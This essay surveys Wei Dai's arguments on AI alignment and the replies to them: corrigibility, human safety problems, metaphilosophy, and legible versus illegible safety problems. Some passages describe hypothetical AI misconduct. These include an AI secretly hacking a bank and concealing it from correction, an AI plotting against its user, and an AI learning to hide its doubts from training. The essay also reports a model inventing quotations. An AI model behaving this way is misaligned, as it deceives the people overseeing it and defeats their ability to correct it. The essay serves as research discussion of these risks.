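In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (April 2018), Dai asked whether such an overseer would still know enough to be corrigible. He gave the example of a fluent translator, who knows far more about a language than they can put into words, but can use much of that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. Dai thought the same was true of being helpful, which depends on a sense of what other people mean and what they would object to. If you asked an AI without that sense to make you some money, it might secretly hack into a bank, not knowing that this was against your morals. The AI could try to learn the missing knowledge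 from other people later, but large pieces would again risk corrupting those people, and small pieces would again leave out what the AI needs to know.

Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a mistake but not a failure of corrigibility, unless the AI hid the theft because it knew you would correct it. He expected a competent AI to avoid such an obvious error, and thought that an AI that made a few mistakes but never resisted correction could still improve over time. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigibility", and added a note to his post. Christiano took some of the blame, saying his earlier explanation had been unclear. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess at the time about how amplification could work. He had been offering prizes for criticism of his approach, and awarded $5,000 to the post and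 the discussion around it.

Dai and Christiano then argued about what "alignment" means. Dai asked about an AI that runs simulations containing suffering minds because it failed to realise that its user would care. Christiano said it was still aligned, because it was trying to do what its user wanted but had made a moral error. He said an AI that secretly plotted to kill everyone would not be aligned, because it would know that its user objected. Dai worried that readers would misunderstand this definition, because MIRI used the same word for a much larger set of problems. Someone who heard that Christiano had a promising approach to alignment might think it was meant to solve all of them. They discussed it further offline, and Christiano wrote a post to explain his definition.

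Christiano did not claim that his method would solve Dai's problem. In the same thread, he offered to say more explicitly that it might lead to a world where moral progress had slowed relative to other kinds, because people had not been able to automate it. He hoped for an AI that could at least discuss that risk sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits. The two agreed on a good deal of what the method would not solve, but Dai was much more worried.

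Dai and Christiano discussed this again in December. Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai said it had changed his estimate of how common those inputs are. He had thought they were rare, like the cases that trigger software bugs, but now thought that people probably behave sensibly only on a small region of inputs and badly on those all around it. Christiano called their remaining disagreement mild and quantitative. He supported work on the problem, but thought he was better placed to continue his own work.

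Dai also disagreed with Shah's hope that carefully training an AI's supervisors would remove the difficulty. He argued that training might make the supervisors safer, but the finished AI would still take requests from ordinary users, whom the supervisors could not replace. For the users, he suggested research into what corrupts human values, AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and institutions that make such corruption less likely.

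### Why Dai expects philosophy to fall behind

Dai made human safety problems part of a larger argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, posted in February 2019. He thinks a good long-term future depends on correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, and at first he saw three ways to get them. People could answer all the important questions before building a powerful AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, by which he means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and program the result into the AI. Or the AI could learn to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of them.

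Others later suggested two more, which he said made him slightly more optimistic. Humanity could stop technological progress after building AI and spend thousands or millions of years thinking, an idea known as the long reflection. Alternatively, corrigible AIs could protect users who care about philosophy until those users had worked out the answers. Dai wrote about human safety problems partly in response to this last suggestion, because it requires users to keep their values intact for a long time while surrounded by powerful AIs. If AI companies kept control to protect users, the enormous power they held could corrupt them too.

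Someone objected that this was an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, and that finding only difficult approaches after years of work is some evidence that a problem is hard. He also granted that there is a significant chance humanity will be lucky and the philosophy needed for a fairly good future will turn out to be easy, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

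His argument also depends on timing. New technology forces new moral decisions on people, like the one about the creatures in the game. If AI speeds up technology more than philosophy, these decisions will arrive faster than people can think them through. Dai has several reasons to expect this, mainly that philosophy lacks the kind of feedback that science and engineering have. A scientist can run an experiment, and an engineer can see whether a machine works. Even a few such tests keep research from going too far wrong, so developers can train an AI intensively to get better at it. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, but no program can do this for a theory of what people owe to simulated minds (this example is not Dai's).

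In 2018 Dai had made a similar point using the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. "Is there a solution that passes this quick test?" is near the bottom, and "Is there a move that wins against every reply?" is one level higher. Each further alternation can add another level. He feared that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up progress on problems low in the hierarchy, while philosophy may belong much higher or outside it. This is only an analogy, but it fits one feature of philosophical argument, which has to survive objections nobody has thought of yet.

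In "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy", also from February 2019, Dai discussed training an AI on existing human philosophy and considered it riskier than leaving the work to humans. The AI might learn to produce philosophy that convinces readers while steadily leading them astray, and he asked how anyone would know without a better understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Solving metaphilosophy first would help, but that is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that was bad at philosophy might not be much use for it. Customers also pay far more for technical ability than for philosophical competence, and Dai expects developers to spend accordingly.

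Shah was not convinced that the gap would grow. Humans are already much better at technology than at philosophy, and he expected AI systems to have roughly the same mixture of abilities as the people they learn from. He added that the internet has plenty of philosophy to train on. Dai answered that there is far more science and engineering, and that it comes with experimental results. Shah accepted this for AI that does research directly, but he thought an AI would probably have to work through something like human reasoning in either field. In that case, he said, Dai had given a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy but had not shown that the gap would grow.

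Dai later suggested that alignment training itself could make an AI worse at philosophy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that because nobody has settled what values are, a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about this too. It should take seriously the possibility that there is an objective morality, which might sometimes require it to act against human wishes. But then it can't be sure that serving humans is right, and training that rewards it for being sure will discourage good reasoning. The AI might come to believe that there are no moral facts because training penalizes that belief least, or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

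The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect its motivations. One reader suggested separating the two, so that one system does philosophical research with no sense of itself as an agent, while others follow instructions or make plans for people. This could remove the conflict Dai describes, if anyone can build systems that stay separate. The research system's designers would still have to decide which of its answers to reward, so the problem of feedback would remain. Dai wrote that, apart from a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope had been for AI that was both aligned and good at philosophy, and that this argument had reduced that hope.

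In June 2026, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Dai about much the same questions, including whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial decisions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed extremely persuasive AI and "illegible problems", his term for safety problems that decision-makers are unlikely to see or understand.

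### Who took up the idea

Dai was puzzled in 2018 that he seemed to be the first to publicise the parallel between human values and machine learning. Most of the researchers he had raised it with privately had said nothing. The replies to his post suggested that parts of the idea were already familiar. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had discussed whether people have adversarial examples, though usually in vision, and Shah had begun applying distributional shift to human values in conversation that May. Christiano had written about "corrupt states". Shah also had a more optimistic explanation for the silence, that people who agree with a post usually don't comment on it. Dai added a name and a single framework for worries that others had treated separately.

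In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Dai's two December posts a second prize of $2,500 in a competition that Christiano funded. A researcher who catalogued the arguments for working on AI safety told Dai that his ideas were the main inspiration for one of the entries, which argued that people have no political or psychological arrangement they can trust to work well in the long term. Shah had planned to tell his newsletter's readers that he was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought would "just work". After debating with Dai, he removed the claim because he had no good argument for it, although he remained optimistic.

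A member of DeepMind's safety team told Dai that they were "definitely thinking about this problem" but had left it out of a paper on aligning one AI with one user, which they considered the hardest technical part. Dai disagreed with this division because a single user can have human safety problems too.

The name has not spread far on the forums where he introduced it. AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page collects posts on the subject but still has no description of it. Dai wrote the four posts that readers rank as most relevant, and the fifth is a general plan for AI safety by Sam Bowman of Anthropic. About thirty later posts and comments link to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, compared with nearly a hundred for Dai's first post on updateless decision theory. Some of the thirty are duplicates, and several are by Dai.

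The underlying questions have spread more widely than the term "human safety problems". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes training AIs to reason about complex philosophical questions when the stakes are high. Another episode of Forethought's podcast covers whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy if its work was too advanced for them to evaluate. Dai had asked Shah almost the same question in 2019, but others could easily have reached it without him.

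## Objections to Dai's focus on philosophy, and Dai's replies

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, posted to LessWrong in September 2023, Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. He described how each question led him to another behind it, taking him from the philosophy of science at 15 to probability theory at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he guessed that 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far didn't take it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned whether AI would be good at philosophy. He was reluctant to fund a prize himself, partly because it might attract people who didn't think carefully enough.

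Dai also described four colleagues, whom he left unnamed because most of the conversations were private. One expects the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if it is aligned, to copy human minds into computers, where they can answer the philosophical questions. Another has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy, but is too busy to write it up. A third thinks about metaphilosophy while doing other work. The fourth considers it important and neglected, but is better suited to alignment. The four had not told Dai that the problem was imaginary, but none was working on it full time. Dai wrote all of the top five posts on *Meta-Philosophy*, LessWrong's page for the subject.

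### Does philosophy need feedback from the world?

Connor Leahy, who was then running the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote a long and friendly criticism under the post. He thought "metaphilosophy" was so broad that thinking hard enough about anything would lead to it, and that reaching such a broad concept was usually a sign of confusion. He also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking their reasoning against the world. He expected to clear up more philosophy by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation.

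Dai found this hard to make sense of. He asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to clarify and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that people learn almost everything difficult through feedback, and that even physicists need particle accelerators. He said that running a company, raising money and debating people had made him less confused about practical decisions and his own values. That may well be true, but Dai had asked for an example of someone solving a philosophical problem, and this isn't one. Dai agrees that people reason badly without feedback, but he sees this as the reason philosophy may fall dangerously far behind technology, while Leahy sees it as a reason to work on something else first.

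Another reader suggested that philosophers borrow rules of thumb from areas that do have feedback, and that their errors grow as they move further from those areas. Dai said this didn't match how he had come to work on anthropic reasoning and decision theory. The reader offered the example of the "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, which started in real betting and became an argument about rationality in general. The example is a good one because it is closely related to the argument about losing pennies that Dai criticised in 2009. But it doesn't answer Dai's other question, which was how such coarse rules could explain detailed philosophical reasoning or help anyone build an AI that does such reasoning well.

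Leahy also suspected that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. A third participant argued that it would make the work more urgent, because if philosophy has no right method for an AI to discover, people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand decisions to something smarter. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position", but thought the world first needed more time.

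Lukas Gloor, who has written at length against objective moral facts, thought Dai might be mistaking indecision for uncertainty. You can investigate a question that has an objective answer, but if two styles of philosophy each rely on concepts that the other rejects, there may be nothing to discover, and you have to choose one. Gloor has chosen, and because most prominent alignment researchers reason in the same style, he would be fairly happy for them to label an AI's training data. Dai considers it an open question whether there is anything to discover, so this will mainly reassure people who already share Gloor's view.

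The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy would start with a mathematical theory of agents, then use it to model an agent that thinks about philosophy. She believes "philosophy" is just the name for subjects where people haven't yet agreed on what counts as success. In a later exchange in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, his running thread of brief posts, she argued that theoretical computer science has finally made philosophical problems tractable. She also warned against scepticism so thorough that it rules out every half-formed idea. Dai's own work partly supports her, because he arrived at updateless decision theory by treating the agent as a program. But fourteen years later he was still listing basic problems that the theory had not solved.

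Leahy's practical objection was that humanity might not survive long enough to benefit from better philosophy. He wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. From a selfish point of view, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense. Leahy thought such futures were extremely unlikely, and that ordinary decent values would be good enough to avoid most of them.

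Dai then asked what would happen to the extra time if someone solved alignment, or seemed to. Most campaigners want a pause because a misaligned AI might take over. A solution would remove that reason, but people would still be just as open to manipulation and corruption. Leahy agreed that his plan was only a partial remedy, but thought it would still gain a useful amount of time. By this point both men were arguing for a slowdown. Leahy had given a good reason for most people to work on regulation, but that doesn't mean almost nobody should work on philosophy.

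Dai also chose metaphilosophy because, of all the AI-related topics he could work on, it seemed the least likely to do harm, and Leahy respected this. But Dai has listed ways greater philosophical competence could backfire. One reader thought the list omitted the biggest danger, that AIs might become clever enough to discover harmful ideas before they were wise enough to handle them carefully.

### Could the philosophy wait for better AI?

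If people can build a corrigible AI, they may not need to settle philosophical questions beforehand, because they can correct it later. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), one reader asked Dai which problems were most urgent. Dai answered only with a link to one of his comments on morality. The reader took this to mean that someone must decide when and how to correct the AI, and that public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones.

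The reader proposed devising a test of philosophical competence, searching the world for talent, and letting the winners think in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, the reader suggested forming twenty separate groups, picking one at random, and waiting thirty years before acting on its conclusions. But the plan would check the test by having outsiders rank existing philosophers by ability, so it assumes that someone can already recognise good philosophy. Another participant objected that the plan only moves the problem from the AI to whoever controls it.

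Elsewhere, Dai has answered more directly that some mistakes could come too early for a later AI to help. People might lock in their values too soon, or give up too much control in a badly judged negotiation with an AI. The process of creating an AI might itself be unethical. If he is right, putting off the philosophy is safe only if people also put off the decisions that depend on it.

A reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought alignment would fix an AI's bad philosophy. If an AI told to maximise ethical goodness acts on its own bad philosophy, it isn't doing what its user meant, so it isn't aligned. A competent aligned AI would know that its philosophy was weak, work hard to improve it, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. This describes well what a safe AI should do, but it depends on the AI noticing its own philosophical errors. Dai's concern is that an AI could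 be excellent at science and still fail to notice them.

Another reader asked why language models should be worse at philosophy than at the many other things they did well. Dai wasn't sure they would be, but he thought it very risky to count on them. A model might learn good philosophy from its training data, but users might not know how to elicit it. Developers might train the ability away by rewarding arguments that please people. Or they might discover the weakness only after building the AI, when nobody would want to tell investors that their money was gone because deploying the AI would slow philosophy relative to everything else.

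The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy* (2026), and rates current models as better philosophers than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. The blogger thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that answer important moral questions correctly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans came to know some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so developers who aim for philosophical ability should be able to do better.

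One of the blogger's proposals is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning. Developers would use the grades to train better AIs, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own. Dai had already said in 2023 that people often can't, and gave as his example the many professional philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those philosophers would say that Dai is mistaken, so the example doesn't settle who is right, but it does show how hard it would be to find graders whom everyone trusts. In an episode of Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse also doubts that AIs can evaluate one another's philosophy as well as the plan requires.

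Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan from Carl Shulman, which deals more directly with philosophy's lack of feedback. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would then test which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and ask that AI about philosophy. The last step is the weak one because, as the blogger concedes, the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about morality, which could depend on starting with the right intuitions. The blogger also accepts that an AI only as good as the sharpest human philosophers would probably miss most of the future's potential value, but thinks it would still make better decisions than people do. Dai could agree and still worry that such an AI would not keep up with technology.

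### Is the problem too big to work on?

In 2023, one reader made a more specific version of the complaint that Dai's ideas are impractical. Yudkowsky had built a community around rationality by writing essays and fan fiction, and MIRI had attracted researchers by regularly producing technical results. If Dai had spent the years from 35 to 45 publishing regular progress reports on metaphilosophy, the reader thought, he would at least have a small following. Leahy advised him to found an institution, and someone else suggested running retreats. This is fair criticism of how Dai has promoted the subject, though it doesn't bear on whether the subject matters. But Dai would have had little to report, since he had said in the post that he wasn't making much progress on his own.

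In 2026, a commenter objected that the problem was too broad. They accepted that someone should work on metaphilosophy, but thought the goal should be far narrower than solving every problem or finding the perfect truth about everything. They worried that Dai and others might otherwise invent a problem nobody can solve, then use the lack of a solution to justify a very costly pause in AI development. The commenter thought people could secure 80 or 90 percent of the future's value by combining some philosophy with politics and bargains between groups with different values. Another participant replied that narrowing the question too early would lead researchers back to the strategies they hoped to replace. This participant wanted at least one person working on the problem full time, but disliked the word "metaphilosophy", which many people associate with someone to avoid.

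Dai connects the problem of AI-powered manipulation to the case for a long pause in AI development, because he thinks protecting people from it may require solving metaphilosophy. He expects that to take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Some readers replied that governments will never agree to a pause that long. Others doubted that a few decades would be enough for problems people have worked on for centuries.

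Dai has suggested that a first pause should end once people know how to build aligned AIs that are good at both philosophy and strategy, which is a narrower goal than solving all of philosophy. He thinks any later pauses would then be much easier to arrange. But he hasn't said how anyone could tell that an AI was good enough, and until someone does, the commenter has reason to worry about a pause with no clear end. Dai can fairly reply that ignoring a problem may still be dangerous even if the problem is hard to define.

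### Does solving visible problems make hidden ones worse?

Dai's most widely read recent argument is about which safety problems to work on. He thought of it one morning in November 2025, while wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had been asking for more philosophers in the field for years.

He distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from illegible ones, which they can't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well do so while an illegible one remains. So when researchers solve a legible problem, they bring deployment forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. For example, if the last legible problem would take five years to solve and an illegible one would take eight,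 deployment would come three years before the illegible problem is solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, deployment would come five years before.

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. He argued that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He was amazed that nobody had written this down before. One commenter replied that it was implicit in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who looks for problems that AI companies aren't working on yet but will need to solve by the time their systems are transformative. On that reading, Dai and many technical researchers agree about the principle but disagree about which problems leaders will notice in time without help.

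Dai's argument assumes that leaders will delay deployment over problems they can see, and several readers doubted this. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". One reader expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic fault. Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to hold up deployment". It does, but if only a few problems ever delay a release, the argument covers much less, because work on the others does no harm of this kind.

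One commenter applied this to Carlsmith, assuming that he would work on the document on how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter argued that Anthropic was unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document, so without Carlsmith it would release the same AI just as soon, with worse guidance. Someone else suggested that a philosopher inside the company could make hidden problems visible. Dai called this a good point and hoped that Carlsmith would do so.

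The alignment researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of the argument's form, which is that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly to it. The usual answer to such arguments is that good things are good. Dai replied that the familiar case against making AI more capable has the same form. Wentworth thought that case was different because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even a very capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Dai had the better of this exchange, but showed only that arguments of this form aren't always bad. Whether solving a particular problem would speed up deployment still depends on how companies behave.

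Wentworth had a different worry, that researchers often make hidden problems worse by the way they solve visible ones. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano had defended that kind of work, and Dai gives his argument in a footnote. Christiano argued that researchers may need to learn from aligning current AIs before they can align ones too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai would question how strong this dependency is and whether some even less visible problems are safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter added that problems often become easier to solve when they become visible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Dai had compared problems on the assumption that they were equally tractable, which they seldom are.

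Many readers also wanted examples. Dai had deliberately left them out because readers who couldn't see a hidden problem would probably dismiss it. He relented a few days later and published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he has tried to explain over the years. One is that advanced AIs may coordinate so well that ever larger organisations win out, concentrating power. Another is that attackers may have a lasting advantage, so that building better defences achieves less than people hope. A third is that short pauses may do surprisingly little good, because there are many separate risks, each of which takes time to address. He says that some problems on the list have become more legible, perhaps partly because of him, while others are still illegible to many of the people who matter.

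After writing the list, Dai found it "hard not to feel some hopelessness" about explaining all of it to the right people. He had some hope that future AI advisers would understand these problems, but many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need to be good at philosophy. He had just asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to comment on the discussion of legible problems, and it had invented a contribution from Christiano. It apologised, but its correction included invented contributions from Yudkowsky and others. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so its mistakes are poor evidence about later models.

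Dai thinks it might work better to persuade leaders that they are probably missing important problems, which makes it very risky to decide based only on the ones they can see. This avoids having to explain each problem. But leaders can never rule out hidden problems, so the advice needs a standard for when the remaining risk is low enough. Without one, it would forbid every deployment, and the 2026 complaint about a pause with no clear end would apply again.

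### What philosophers have told him

Dai has compared AI companies to a firm that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. When he made the comparison, the only professional philosopher he knew of at these companies was Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He adds that the situation is worse than in physics, because philosophers have no settled theory of ethics that alignment researchers could learn.

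One philosopher told Dai that the problems he had listed were important, but that AI researchers didn't seem very interested in this kind of work. Dai took this as a sign that the problems were illegible to researchers as well as to leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former philosophy graduate student, questioned whether Dai was as alone as he thought. Kokotajlo guessed that a few hundred people a year follow the same path from one question to the next, enter graduate school, and settle for publishing good papers on some smaller question.

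Dai asked whether such people try hard enough to find flaws in their own ideas. Kokotajlo said this was probably part of the problem, since the job market rewards candidates who defend their views dogmatically. One professor had a cynical theory that it helps to leave an interesting flaw in a paper unmentioned, because the reviewers will spot it, see that they could easily write a paper of their own about it, and recommend the original for publication.
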